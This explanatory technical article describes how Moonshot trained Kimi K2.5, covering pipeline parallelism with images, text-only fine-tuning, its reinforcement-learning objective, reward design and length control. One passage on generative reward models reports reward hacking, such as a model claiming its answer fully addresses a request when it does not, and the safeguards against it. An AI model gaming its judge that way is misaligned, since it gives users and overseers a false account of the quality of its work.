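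The paper doesn't state how many GPUs the run used. By the estimate above, a single group of 256 GPUs would have needed about 380 to 890 days for the joint stage, but Moonshot released K2.5 only about 200 days after K2. If the joint stage began around K2's release, Moonshot must have used at least two to five groups, and probably more, since fine-tuning and reinforcement learning had to fit into the same period.

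### How images unbalance the pipeline

A pipeline runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so it works best when every stage has the same amount of work. This is easy with text because every micro-batch has the same number of tokens and the layers are nearly identical.

The vision encoder is usually put in the first stage, next to the table that converts text tokens to vectors. The first stage's work then varies between micro-batches. The following estimates, based on the published dimensions of K2 and MoonViT-3D, compare the arithmetic in that stage's forward pass for 256 text tokens and 256 image tokens.

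| Source of the 256 tokens | Language model layers | Encoder | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| One picture, 448 × 448 pixels | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Four video frames of that size | 1.0 | 5.3 | 6.3 |

Video is the worst case because the encoder has to process all four frames before it averages them into 256 tokens. The other 15 stages wait while the first stage processes a clip. Memory use varies in the same way, and a micro-batch with many large images could exceed the first stage's available memory.

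For Kimi-VL, Moonshot manually assigned fewer language model layers to the first stage to leave memory for the encoder. But no fixed division of layers can suit both a page of text and a video, and the change kept Moonshot from reusing a layout it had already optimised for text.

### The Decoupled Encoder Process

K2.5's solution takes the encoder out of the pipeline. This is possible because the encoder comes first in the forward pass and last in the backward pass, so the language model never has to stop halfway and wait for it. Moonshot calls the method the Decoupled Encoder Process. Each training step has three parts:

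1. **Vision forward pass.** Every GPU holds a full copy of the encoder. The program divides all the images in the batch among the GPUs, using the number of images or patches to give each about the same work. The GPUs encode their images, send the resulting vectors to the first pipeline stage, and discard all the encoder's activations.
2. **Language model training.** The pipeline runs forwards and backwards as it would for text, with the image vectors as finished inputs. At the end, the program has a gradient for every image vector, which shows how a small change to that vector would affect the loss.
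3. **Vision recomputation and backward pass.** The GPUs encode the images a second time to recover the activations they discarded. They then use the gradients from the previous part to work out the corrections to the encoder's weights.

The encoder is small enough to copy to every GPU. Its weights take up less than a gigabyte at 16 bits, compared with about 2 terabytes for the language model.

Discarding the activations keeps the language model's part of the step unchanged. If they stayed in memory while the pipeline ran, they would take space that the text layout needs, and Moonshot would have to adjust that layout again. However, discarding them requires a second forward pass through the encoder. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so the extra pass increases the encoder's work by about a third. The Kimi Team notes that LongCat-Flash-Omni, a model from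 around the same time, uses a similar approach.

Moonshot reports that multimodal training with this method was 90% as efficient as text-only training, but doesn't define efficiency. If it means tokens per second, the joint stage took about 11% longer than a text-only run on the same number of tokens. That is a good result, though the paper slightly overstates it by calling this "negligible additional overhead". The extra time would be a tenth of the joint stage, or 240,000 to 550,000 GPU-hours by the estimate above.

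Moonshot doesn't explain what accounts for the missing 10%. With only still images of 448 by 448 pixels and a vision ratio of 10% to 20%, the encoder would add just 1% to 2% to the language model's computation. Video could add up to about 9% if it supplied all the vision tokens at a ratio of 20%. Moving the image vectors between GPUs also takes time. The paper doesn't give a speed for the older design, which had the encoder in the first stage, so readers can't calculate how much time the new method saved.

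## Supervised fine-tuning without images

After mid-training, K2.5 could predict the text accompanying an image, but it hadn't learned to work as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning teaches this by training the model to imitate example conversations. Developers of vision-language models normally include images in some of the examples. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026), for instance, describes fine-tuning a model first on text and then in four further stages with images. Moonshot left images out of this stage and calls the method "zero-vision SFT".

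### The cold-start problem

A model that can interpret an image doesn't automatically use tools on it. If a user asks for the serial number printed in tiny type in the corner of a photograph, a pretrained model tends to answer straight away instead of zooming in, even if it has a tool for that. According to *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models often call such tools less than once per task and struggle to combine several calls.

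Reinforcement learning can't easily fix this alone. It makes successful behaviour more likely, so the model must already succeed occasionally. If the model never zooms in, training can't reward zooming, which is known as the cold-start problem. *EmbodyAgent* (2026) reports an extreme case, in which a nine-billion-parameter vision-language model had to respond with code and tool calls in a set format. Before fine-tuning, it failed in all 100 test situations.

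The usual remedy is to train the model on worked examples, each with a picture, a question and the tool calls that lead to the answer. People write these by hand or prompt a model to produce them. The Kimi Team argues in *Kimi K2.5* that such examples lack variety and often cover only simple diagrams and basic operations, such as cropping, rotating and flipping. Good text-only examples are much easier to find.

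### Python in place of image tools

Moonshot replaced the image tools with one general tool, IPython, an interactive version of Python. The model writes a few lines of code, gets the result, and can then use it in more code. It can crop an image with one line of code that selects rows and columns of pixels. It can also do things that a fixed set of tools wouldn't cover, such as estimating an object's size by separating it from the background and counting its pixels.

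Text examples can teach a model to work this way. An example might ask which region in a spreadsheet had the highest sales, with an answer that loads the file, filters the rows, adds up the numbers and checks the total. Fine-tuning usually applies the next-token loss only to what the assistant should write, leaving out the question and any tool output, as in *EmbodyAgent*. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a report on another family of multimodal models, also leaves tool outputs out of the loss, so that the model uses them without learning to generate them. In the spreadsheet example, the model would learn to write the reasoning, the code and the answer, but not to predict the file's contents. Moonshot doesn't say which tokens it includes in the loss.

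Because the examples contain no images, they train only the language model, and Moonshot relies on the new behaviour carrying over to images. For example, a model that has learned to write code when a text question needs an exact count should do the same when the question includes an image. The Kimi Team thinks this works because joint pre-training had already closely linked images and text.

It is unclear how big a leap this is. Python code can process an image file without the model receiving the picture, and Moonshot doesn't say whether its text examples included such code. K2.5's pretraining data also included visual problems with answers, and screenshots followed by actions, so "zero-vision" describes only the fine-tuning stage.

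### Counting the pixels of a pie chart

In one of Moonshot's published examples, a user asks what percentage of a pie chart is green and blue. K2.5 proceeds as follows:

1. It identifies the picture as a pie chart with a red, a blue and a green section.
2. It writes code that converts each pixel's colour to hue, saturation and brightness. Hue is a position on the colour wheel, so one range of hues covers both light and dark blue.
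3. It sets a range of hues for each section. Red needs two ranges, 0 to 10 and 160 to 180, because the scale runs in a circle that starts and ends at red.
4. It runs the code, which counts the pixels in each section.

| Section | Pixels | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 26,994 | 45.9% |
| Blue | 13,752 | 23.4% |
| Green | 18,032 | 30.7% |
| Sum | 58,778 | 100% |

Green and blue together have 31,784 pixels, or 54.1% of the sum.

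The code also counted all coloured pixels and found 61,609, which is 2,831 more than the three sections contain. K2.5 attributed the extra pixels to black borders or blended colours at the edges, and divided by the smaller total. That is sensible, but it affects the answer. Green and blue together would make up 51.6% of the chart if the extra pixels were all red, and 56.2% if they were all green or blue. The Kimi Team doesn't give the chart's true values, so readers can't check the result.

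Only the first step requires vision. K2.5 then writes code, reads the printed numbers, finds that they don't add up and chooses what to divide by, all of which a model could learn from spreadsheets.

### Where the model still has to look

Another user asks K2.5 to help an ant walk through a maze. The model's code first turns the picture into pure black and white, a step called binarization, so that every pixel is either wall or passage. It then runs a breadth-first search, which marks all the passage pixels one step from the start, then those two steps away, and so on. When the search reaches the goal, the program traces the steps back to get a shortest path, which had 3,288 points.

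K2.5 estimated the start and goal of the search by looking at the image, placing a small bell at about (50, 250) and the ant at about (980, 450). It then treated the bell as the start and the ant as the finish, although the user wanted to get the ant through the maze. Running the search in Python can't correct a mistake like this. The line drawn on the picture is the same in either direction, but the written directions presumably run backwards for the ant.

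Vision matters even more in a spot-the-difference puzzle. K2.5's code compared two pictures pixel by pixel and found 27 regions that differed, many of them overlapping. K2.5 wrote that it would narrow these to eight major differences, but it listed ten. The code can find where two pictures differ, but the model has to determine which regions belong to the same difference and what changed.

Moonshot selected these examples, and they come from the finished K2.5, which had also been through reinforcement learning. They illustrate the method well, but the model may have been much less capable right after supervised fine-tuning.

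### How Moonshot made the text examples

Moonshot generated the candidate answers with K2, K2 Thinking and its unreleased expert models. It built a separate process for each subject area, combining human annotation, prompt engineering and several rounds of checking. These processes produced a large dataset with varied prompts and detailed reasoning, meant to teach the model to reason while interacting with users and to call tools precisely.

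Moonshot may also have left out images because K2 and K2 Thinking, which it used to write answers, accept only text and couldn't have written good answers about pictures. Moonshot doesn't mention this reason.

Moonshot doesn't disclose the number of examples, how many came from each model, or how many answers it rejected. It also doesn't describe the checks. A check might mean running the code for a coding task, or having another model grade an essay, which is far less reliable.

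### The evidence from Moonshot

When Moonshot continued with reinforcement learning on image tasks, the model's scores kept rising on four vision benchmarks, which is good evidence that text-only fine-tuning is a workable starting point. It is weaker evidence about tool use, because all four benchmarks consist of questions about images, and the Kimi Team doesn't say whether the model could run Python while answering them. The fine-tuned model also sometimes ignored the image it was given.

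Moonshot gives much less evidence that text-only examples work *better* than a mix of text and images. In its introduction, *Kimi K2.5* states as a finding that visual examples designed by people hurt generalization. The fuller account mentions only "preliminary experiments", in which adding visual examples gave "much worse" results on visual and agentic tasks. Moonshot publishes no scores from these experiments and doesn't say how many visual examples it used or where they came from.

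The Kimi Team suggests that a lack of high-quality visual data may have caused the poor results. If so, the experiments show only that bad visual examples are worse than none, and good ones might still help.

Good examples of visual tool use are hard to make. Many developers take them from a much stronger model, but *ToolVision* (2026) argues that these examples often don't suit the model being trained. The stronger model may read small print directly when the weaker one needs a text-recognition tool, or it may choose where to crop based on details that the weaker model can't make out. *ToolVision* therefore uses a group of models to score whether each tool call produces evidence that a model the size of the weaker one can use, and trains only on examples that pass.

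After reinforcement learning had improved the model, Moonshot returned to visual examples. It collected the model's own attempts at image tasks and used them for further fine-tuning. Because the model produced these examples itself, they suit its abilities, and it doesn't need to imitate a stronger model. This suggests that Moonshot's earlier problem was the quality of its visual examples rather than the presence of images.

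### An outside test of the method

The most direct outside test comes from *Mage-VL* (2026), by Yang, Zhang, Jia and colleagues, a team that includes Microsoft researchers. They cite K2.5 as their inspiration and compare two ways of preparing a small model for reinforcement learning. One model trained on a public set of image data, then on ordinary visual instructions. The other trained on the same image data mixed with text-only instructions in mathematics and code, and skipped the visual instructions. The text instructions had about the same number of tokens as the visual ones they replaced. Both then went through the same kind of reinforcement learning.

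| Average score after reinforcement learning | Visual instructions | Text instructions |
|---|---|---|
| General image questions (9 tests) | 63.7 | 64.4 |
| Reasoning (9 tests) | 33.4 | 41.3 |
| Text and charts (4 tests) | 49.9 | 59.4 |
| Diagrams and counting (2 tests) | 50.5 | 56.9 |
| All 24 tests | 49.0 | 54.3 |

The text-trained model did better on 19 of the 24 tests. It reached its best result after 2,175 steps of reinforcement learning, while the other model took 4,415. The text-trained model averaged 48.4 before reinforcement learning, almost as much as the other model scored afterwards.

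This is a surprisingly strong result for Moonshot's idea, but the two sets of instructions differed in subject as well as in format. Instructions in mathematics and code should help with reasoning whether or not they contain pictures. The team didn't test a mix of these text instructions and visual ones, which is the option Moonshot says it rejected. A test of describing charts also accounts for about a fifth of the overall gap. The model trained on visual instructions scored 47.2 on it, while the other had reached 72.1 before reinforcement learning began.

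The experiment also casts some doubt on Moonshot's explanation. *Mage-VL* lists the lack of joint pretraining on text and images among its main model's weaknesses, and its test models were trained on a comparatively small public dataset. If text-only instructions work for these models too, they may not require joint training on the scale of K2.5's 15 trillion tokens. But none of the 24 tests measures tool use, where joint training could matter more. The released Mage-VL model didn't use the method, though its developers plan to adopt it.

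In *Breaking Failure Cascades* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on medical image questions before reinforcement learning. Scores improved on tests similar to the training data, but the average on other tests fell from 28.94 to 25.05, and the team dropped the fine-tuning stage. The lower average on other tests fits Moonshot's concern about generalization.

*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) offers contrary evidence. The researchers fine-tuned a vision-language model on 1.37 million examples, added an intermediate stage of their own, and then applied reinforcement learning. When they used only 107,000 of the examples, the final average score was 3.7 points lower. The larger, broader set evidently helped, even though the smaller set was chosen more carefully. Neither study tried text-only examples, so neither tests Moonshot's method directly.

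### Anthropic's accusation

On 23 February 2026, less than four weeks after K2.5's release, the American AI company Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax, of harvesting answers from its model Claude to improve their own models. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. Developers routinely distill their own models, as Moonshot did with K2 and K2 Thinking, and Anthropic considers this legitimate. But in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic alleged that the three companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

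Anthropic says Moonshot made over 3.4 million of these exchanges through hundreds of accounts. The requests targeted reasoning and tool use, coding and data analysis, agents that operate computers, and computer vision. Anthropic says Moonshot later tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning. It says it identified the company from request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

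If exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, 3.4 million of them would total 3.4 billion tokens, or about 0.02% of K2.5's joint pre-training. That is still a lot of data for fine-tuning, with about two and a half times as many examples as the larger set in *Beyond SFT-to-RL*.

None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the accusation. A Moonshot employee replied to an accusation in July 2026, but it concerned a later model, Kimi K3. *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (Chow, 2026) reported that the White House official Michael Kratsios had accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation from Claude Fable 5. According to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, the employee, Randy Xia, answered that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model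 in 15 days would be a Guinness World Record. The dates make it implausible that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but they don't rule out a short round of fine-tuning. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reported that researchers also pointed to the lack of evidence for the K3 claims.

It hasn't been proven that Moonshot used Claude's answers to train K2.5. In its February statement, Anthropic didn't name a version of Kimi, give dates for the traffic or publish the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with Moonshot and used the statement to argue for limits on chip exports to China, so outside confirmation would be valuable. Even if Moonshot did send the traffic, it could have used the answers for K2.5, for another model or only for experiments.

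Moonshot names no outside model among the writers of its fine-tuning data, but it doesn't explain how it trained its in-house expert models, so Claude's answers could have reached K2.5 through them. The requests about computer vision would have been of little use for text-only fine-tuning, but they could have supplied image tasks for reinforcement learning.

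## Reinforcement learning on text and images

After fine-tuning on text alone, K2.5 could reason and call tools, but it sometimes ignored the image in a question. To fix this, Moonshot used reinforcement learning, first on image tasks and then on a mix of text and images, with the same update rule throughout.

### One training step

Suppose a problem consists of a photograph of a shelf and the question "How many red books are there?" One training step goes like this:

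1. The model writes several complete answers, called rollouts. They differ because the model picks each token at random, according to its probabilities.
2. A program or another model scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's mean score from each answer's score.
4. It changes the weights so that the tokens in above-average answers become more likely and those in below-average answers less likely.

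If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and three of eight answers are right, the mean score is 0.375. Subtracting the mean gives each right answer +0.625 and each wrong one −0.375. If only one of the eight is right, it gets +0.875, so a right answer has more influence when right answers are rare.

When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. For K2's reinforcement learning, Moonshot therefore chose mathematics, science and logic problems of moderate difficulty, which it judged by how often the fine-tuned model could solve them. Moonshot doesn't state how many answers K2.5 wrote per problem. The Ling Team at Inclusion AI used eight for Ring-1T, another trillion-parameter model, according to *Every Step Evolves* (2025).

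### The objective

The training program tries to raise the following quantity, averaged over all problems:

*L* = (1/*N*) Σ [ clip(*ρ*, *α*, *β*) × (*r* − *r̄*) − *τ* (log *ρ*)² ].

The sum runs over every token of every answer to the problem.

- *ρ* is the token's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, which wrote the answer. It starts near 1 and moves as training changes the weights.
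- *r* is the answer's score and *r̄* is the group's mean. Every token in an answer shares the same difference, including the tokens of a bad step in an answer that turned out right.
- The clip function leaves *ρ* alone between the limits *α* and *β* and replaces it with the nearer limit outside them.
- The last term penalises change in either direction, and *τ* sets its strength. If a token's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3, (log *ρ*)² is 0.16. If it falls from 0.2 to 0.1, it is 0.48.
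- *N* is the total number of tokens in the answers.

Moonshot again used the MuonClip optimizer, which *Kimi K2.5* says "minimizes" this objective. But the printed formula increases when good answers become more likely, so Moonshot presumably flipped the sign in practice.

Dividing by *N* gives every token the same weight, so a 10,000-token answer has ten times the influence of an equally good 1,000-token answer. Ring-1T's objective first divides each answer's sum by that answer's length, which gives the two answers equal influence.

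Moonshot had introduced an earlier version of the rule for a 2025 model, the subject of Du, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi k1.5*, and used it again for K2. That version minimised

(*r* − *r̄* − *τ* log *ρ*)²,

where *ρ* was the ratio for the whole answer. Multiplying out the square gives −2*τ*(*r* − *r̄*) log *ρ* + *τ*²(log *ρ*)², plus a term that doesn't depend on the new weights. K2's rule therefore already had a part that rewards good answers and a part that penalises change. The main differences in K2.5 are that the program computes a ratio for each token and clips it.

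A single ratio for a long answer can't distinguish small changes in many tokens' probabilities from large changes in a few. If each of 20,000 tokens becomes 0.1% more likely, the whole answer becomes about 480 million times more likely. A few tokens with much larger changes could produce the same ratio. With a separate ratio for each token, the program can discard those few tokens and still learn from the rest.

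### Why the probabilities drift apart

Training is meant to change the probabilities, but an unwanted difference also arises because Moonshot, like other developers, uses one program, the inference engine, to write answers quickly and another, the training engine, to compute gradients. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that the two engines round numbers and add them up in different ways, so they give the same token slightly different probabilities even when they load the same weights.

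This mismatch is worse in mixture-of-experts models such as K2.5. A tiny rounding difference can make a router select a different expert, which changes the inputs to every later layer. The Ling Team proves that, under certain conditions, the mismatch grows by at least a constant factor with each training step.

One remedy is importance sampling, which keeps every token and multiplies its gradient by the exact ratio between the two engines' probabilities. This is correct on average, but a few very large ratios can dominate the gradient. For one trained mixture-of-experts model, Yu and colleagues calculated an upper bound on the gradient's error that was more than 20 times higher with exact correction than with none.

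### How K2.5 drops tokens

Moonshot ignores tokens that have drifted too far. It doesn't disclose its limits, but the Ling Team's similar method, IcePop, uses 0.5 and 5. With those limits, a token whose probability rises from 0.02 to 0.06 has a ratio of 3 and counts normally. If the probability rises to 0.15 instead, the ratio is 7.5 and the clip function replaces it with 5. The 5 doesn't depend on the weights, so the token's gradient from the reward is zero.

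In the printed formula, the penalty on change is outside the clip function, so it would still apply to such a token and pull its probability back towards the old value.

The Kimi Team's description is slightly inconsistent. The formula clips the ratio, but according to the text, the program keeps tokens whose *log*-ratio lies between *α* and *β*, both defined as positive. A token whose probability hasn't changed has a log-ratio of zero, so that rule would discard it. The formula must be correct, unless the limits in the text are meant to be the logarithms of *α* and *β*.

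This differs from the best-known clipping rule, which comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), the paper that introduced PPO. PPO computes the objective with and without clipping and uses the smaller value. It therefore ignores a token only if the ratio has already moved far in the direction the score favours. With limits of 0.5 and 5 for both methods, they compare as follows:

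| Ratio | Answer's score | PPO | K2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.5 | Above the mean | Ignores the token | Ignores the token |
| 7.5 | Below the mean | Lowers its probability | Ignores the token |
| 0.2 | Above the mean | Raises its probability | Ignores the token |
| 0.2 | Below the mean | Ignores the token | Ignores the token |

In the two middle rows, PPO corrects a probability that has moved in the wrong direction. That is sensible if training caused the move. But if the ratio is 50 because the two engines compute different probabilities, PPO multiplies the update for a below-average answer by 50. Moonshot gives up the useful corrections to avoid such large updates.

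IcePop treats the two causes of drift separately. It discards a token if the engines give it probabilities that differ too much under the old weights, and applies ordinary PPO clipping to the change in probability that training has caused since. K2.5's formula has only one ratio, which presumably covers both causes.

Fixed limits mostly affect tokens to which the model gives a lower probability, a weakness Yu and colleagues identified in methods of this kind. These tokens are often the ones where the model could continue in different ways. Suppose a token's odds are ten times higher in the training engine than in the inference engine. If the training engine's probability is 10%, the ratio of the two probabilities is 9.1, and a limit of 5 removes the token. If it is 99%, the ratio is only 1.09 and the token stays, although the odds still differ tenfold.

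Yu and colleagues propose a limit that gets tighter as the model's confidence rises. It gave each of the three mixture-of-experts models they tested its best average score on five mathematics benchmarks. They didn't test Moonshot's exact rule, but a similar change might well improve that rule.

The Kimi Team writes that its clipping was essential for stable training on long tasks with many tool calls. The team published no results from runs without clipping, so outsiders can't tell how often those runs would have failed.

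### Scores for tasks with a known answer

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every answer. When a task has a correct result, Moonshot uses a program to score the answer, with a different rule for each kind of visual task. The examples below are invented.

| Task | Basis of the score | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and agent tasks | Whether the result is correct | The answer is 42, so "41" earns nothing |
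| Boxes around objects | Overlap with the true boxes | A box shifted by a fifth of its width scores 0.67 |
| Points on objects | Distance from the true points | A point near a button's centre beats one at its edge |
| Outlines | Overlap with the true shape | 900 of 1,000 correct pixels and 100 wrong ones score 0.82 |
| Reading text (OCR) | Number of character edits needed | "Invoice 1047" read as "lnvoice 1041" needs 2 edits in 12 characters |
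| Counting | Difference from the true number | For 12 birds, "11" beats "7" |
| Visual puzzles | Judgement by Kimi K2 | K2 decides whether the proposed solution works |

For boxes and outlines, overlap is the measure Song and colleagues used in their outline study, the shared area divided by the total area.

An image may contain several objects, so Moonshot combines the overlaps into an F1 score, which balances finding every object against drawing unnecessary boxes. If an image shows three buses and the model draws two boxes, with overlaps of 0.9 and 0.7, the overlaps add up to 1.6. Dividing by the two boxes drawn gives a precision of 0.8, and dividing by the three buses gives a recall of 0.53. On the usual definition, F1 is 2 × 0.8 × 0.53 / (0.8 + 0.53), or 0.64. A third box on an empty stretch of road would lower it to 0.53, so the model can't raise its score by putting boxes everywhere.

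Points have no area, so the program scores them by distance. It first finds the best pairing of predicted and true points, then gives each pair a score that falls with distance along a bell-shaped curve. Moonshot doesn't state the curve's width.

Partial credit is useful because the model learns from differences in score between its attempts at the same image. If only perfect boxes counted, all eight attempts at a difficult image might score zero, even if one was much closer than the others. With partial credit, the model can learn to produce more attempts like that one.

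Partial credit can also reward guessing. If most pictures in the counting data show between two and five objects, answering "three" every time would usually be close. A model that counts the objects would score higher, but guessing might be easier to learn early in training.

K2 can't process images, so it presumably scores the visual puzzles by comparing K2.5's answer with a written solution or a text description of the puzzle. Moonshot doesn't explain the procedure.

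K2's training used thousands of real software problems from GitHub, each with tests that a program could run to check the model's changes to the code. K2.5's training also uses rule-based scores for agent tasks, but Moonshot doesn't say how many of K2's problems it reused.

### Generative reward models

Nobody can write a simple rule that scores an essay or the design of a web page. For such work Moonshot uses generative reward models (GRMs), which are language models that judge answers against written criteria. The criteria for K2.5 include:

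- helpfulness and relevance to the context
- "response readiness", which presumably means that the user can use the answer as it is
- the right level of detail
- strict adherence to instructions
- the visual appeal of things the model makes, such as web pages.

GRMs give graded scores, and Moonshot also applies them to tasks that already have an exact check. For example, if two programs pass all the same tests but one has a much clearer interface, the GRM can score that one higher. Moonshot uses GRMs this way for chat, coding, search and agents that create documents or other products.

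Moonshot hasn't published K2.5's criteria in full, but *Kimi K2* lists some of the earlier ones. To train K2, Moonshot had the model compare pairs of answers using three general criteria: clarity and relevance, natural conversation, and an objective tone without flattery. Human writers added other criteria for particular kinds of requests.

A model trained against a judge may learn to please the judge without improving its answers, which researchers call reward hacking. To prevent this, K2's criteria included rules against opening an answer with a compliment such as "Good question!" and against explaining why the answer is good. Without such rules, a response might score higher by claiming "This response fully addresses your request" even if it doesn't.

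Moonshot also trained K2 with several other safeguards:

- During reinforcement learning, Moonshot kept training the judge on K2's attempts at problems with known answers, to keep its judgements tied to something checkable.
- For complicated instructions, a separate check looked for answers that claimed to follow an instruction but didn't.
- Another judge looked for factual claims that had no support in the material the model was given.

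For K2.5, Moonshot added several alternative sets of criteria for different kinds of task, so that the model couldn't adapt to the quirks of just one set. The exact checks also help, because a program that looks good but fails its tests still loses that part of the score. These precautions are reasonable, but Moonshot doesn't report how often the model fooled its judges, with or without them.

K2's criteria discouraged phrases like "I might be wrong" and favoured direct, decisive answers. Moonshot acknowledges that K2 may sometimes sound more certain than it should as a result. Moonshot doesn't say which of these criteria it kept for K2.5, so it is unclear whether K2.5 has the same problem.

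### Practice on images

The first round of reinforcement learning used tasks that the model could solve only by interpreting an image. The model had to find and count objects, understand charts and documents, and solve scientific and mathematical problems. Moonshot filtered the scientific and mathematical problems to remove those that a model could solve from the text alone, as the Qwen team had done with its fine-tuning data.

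The reward depended only on the result. If a question asked for a value in a chart, the model could read it directly or measure the bars with Python code, and a correct value earned the same reward either way. This let the model discover its own methods, which was important because Moonshot had given it no worked visual examples.

Scores on four vision benchmarks rose steadily during this stage, which is roughly what one would hope for, since the model had to use the image to earn rewards. The stage was meant to stop the model from ignoring images, but the learning curves don't show how often it still did so.

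### Did visual practice improve text skills?

The more surprising result concerns text. Moonshot tested the model before and after visual reinforcement learning on three benchmarks that contain no images.

| Benchmark | Before | After | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (exam questions in many subjects) | 84.7 | 86.4 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 84.3 | 86.4 | 2.1 |
| LongBench v2 (questions about long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 | 2.2 |

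The 1.7-point gain on MMLU-Pro is the smallest but the most reliable. The benchmark has about 12,000 questions, so the gain means roughly 200 more correct answers, far too many to be chance. The 2.1-point gain on GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, means only about four more correct answers, and the 2.2-point gain on LongBench v2, which has 503, means about eleven.

The cause of the gains is much less clear. Moonshot doesn't report a run in which the same model got an equal amount of extra reinforcement learning on text. Such a run might have improved the text scores just as much, or more. The visual tasks also included scientific and mathematical problems, which require some of the knowledge and reasoning that MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond test, so the gains may have come from the subject matter rather than the images.

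The Kimi Team's explanation is that training on visual tasks makes the model less uncertain when it has to extract structured information, as in counting or reading text from an image. The team says this is based on an analysis, which it doesn't publish. The explanation fits LongBench v2 fairly well, since finding facts in a long document resembles finding them on a crowded page. It is less clear why visual training should help with graduate-level chemistry.

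Other researchers have found mixed effects. *Long Grounded Thoughts* (2025) reports that training a seven-billion-parameter model on visual problems raised its MMLU-Pro score by 4.07 points. The model also improved slightly on questions about speech and other sounds, and by about three points on questions about music.

In *Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025), reinforcement learning on image tasks also improved results on MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, another broad exam. But it lowered scores on GSM8K and MATH-500, two text-only mathematics tests. The researchers connect this to "text-only forgetting", the loss of language skills that others had observed after visual training.

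None of Moonshot's three tests is a mathematics test, so they would have missed that kind of damage. The Kimi Team's statement that it saw no degradation of language abilities therefore does not rule out such damage. K2.5 did well on mathematics in the end, but by then it had also been trained further on text.

### Training by ability

Because of the text gains, Moonshot stopped separating text from images in the later, joint stage of reinforcement learning. It divided the training by ability, such as knowledge, reasoning, coding and work as an agent, whereas developers often use one set of specialists for text and another for images.

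Under this arrangement, an algebra problem in words and a geometry problem with a diagram both belong to reasoning. Writing a sorting program and rebuilding a web page from a screenshot both belong to coding. Moonshot trains each group, as well as the GRMs, on both text-only inputs and inputs with images.

The rationale is that reading a diagram and proving something about it are separate geometry skills, and only the first needs images. If the model learns to check its proofs on text problems, doing so should also help on problems with diagrams. Training on both kinds of problem together encourages the model to use the same method for both.

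Moonshot writes that improvements on one type of input "inherently generalize" to the other, which is a stronger claim than its evidence supports. It doesn't compare the new grouping with the old one. It also mentions "domain experts" for the different abilities, but doesn't explain whether these are separate models or how it combined what they learned into the released K2.5.

### Toggle: alternating between short and free answers

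Reinforcement learning tends to make answers longer, because more reasoning often leads to a better score. Long answers are slow and expensive to generate, so for K2, Moonshot gave each type of task a token limit, then cut off and penalized any answer that exceeded it.

This had a cost that the Kimi Team calls length overfitting. Models trained under a strict limit learned to stop early, and they often failed to make good use of extra tokens on hard problems later. Moonshot's solution, Toggle, alternates between training with a limit and training without one:

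*r̃* = *r* if *a* < *λ* or length ≤ budget, and 0 otherwise (limited phase)

*r̃* = *r* (free phase)

Here *r* is the ordinary score, *r̃* is the score that the training program uses, *a* is the mean score of the model's answers to the problem, and *λ* is a fixed threshold. The phases switch every *m* steps. If *m* is 10, the first ten steps apply the limit, the next ten don't, and so on. In the free phase, answers can run to the model's maximum length.

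Because of the condition on *a*, the limit applies only to problems the model already solves fairly often. On problems it usually gets wrong, the model can use any number of tokens in both phases.

At the start of training, the program sets each problem's budget to a chosen percentile of the lengths of its correct answers. Moonshot doesn't disclose the percentile or the values of *λ* and *m*.

For example, suppose the program uses the 50th percentile and *λ* is 0.5. The model writes eight answers, six of them correct, so *a* is 0.75 and the limit applies. The correct answers have 4,000, 6,000, 8,000, 10,000, 12,000 and 20,000 tokens, so the budget is their median, 9,000. To keep the example short, the table scores the same eight answers that set the budget. The numbers in brackets are each score minus the group's mean.

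| Tokens | Correct | Limited phase | Free phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | Yes | 1 (+0.625) | 1 (+0.25) |
| 6,000 | Yes | 1 (+0.625) | 1 (+0.25) |
| 7,000 | No | 0 (−0.375) | 0 (−0.75) |
| 8,000 | Yes | 1 (+0.625) | 1 (+0.25) |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0 (−0.375) | 1 (+0.25) |
| 12,000 | Yes | 0 (−0.375) | 1 (+0.25) |
| 15,000 | No | 0 (−0.375) | 0 (−0.75) |
| 20,000 | Yes | 0 (−0.375) | 1 (+0.25) |

In the limited phase, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets the same score as a wrong one, so the model learns to avoid both. In the free phase, that answer counts as correct because length doesn't affect the score. If only three of the eight answers had been correct, *a* would have been 0.375, below the threshold, and the scores would have been the same in both phases.

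The budget stays fixed for the rest of training. If the program kept recalculating it, the median would fall as the answers got shorter, and the model would have to keep shortening them. If all of the model's first attempts at a problem fail, there are no correct answers whose lengths could set a budget. Moonshot doesn't explain what happens if the model learns to solve that problem later.

The Kimi Team tested Toggle on K2 Thinking, the earlier text-only reasoning model. Answers became 25% to 30% shorter on average, with almost no loss in test scores. The model repeated fewer checks and wrote out fewer mechanical calculations. When the team trained the model only on mathematics and programming problems, answers also became shorter on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, and scores fell slightly.

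This is good evidence that Toggle saves tokens. It is weaker evidence that alternating is better than a constant limit, because the Kimi Team publishes no comparison between the two. It also doesn't show that a model trained with Toggle makes better use of extra tokens on hard problems, which was the reason for adding the free phase.

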